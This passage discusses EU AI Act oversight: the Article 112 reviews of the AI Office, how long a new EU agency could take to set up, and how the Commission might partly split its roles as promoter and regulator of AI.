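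Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028, and the possible need for an EU agency by August 2029. In both cases the Commission will be judging its own performance. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority took almost three years from proposal to law and needs about four more to become fully operational. At that pace, an agency proposed in August 2029 would be fully operational in mid-2036. Zenner and Koomen want to start earlier, through the negotiations on the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

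The Commission could partly separate its roles as promoter and regulator of AI without new legislation. It created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, so it could move the promotion units to another department and make a different commissioner responsible for enforcement. The separation would be only partial because the same 27 commissioners would still vote on the fines.
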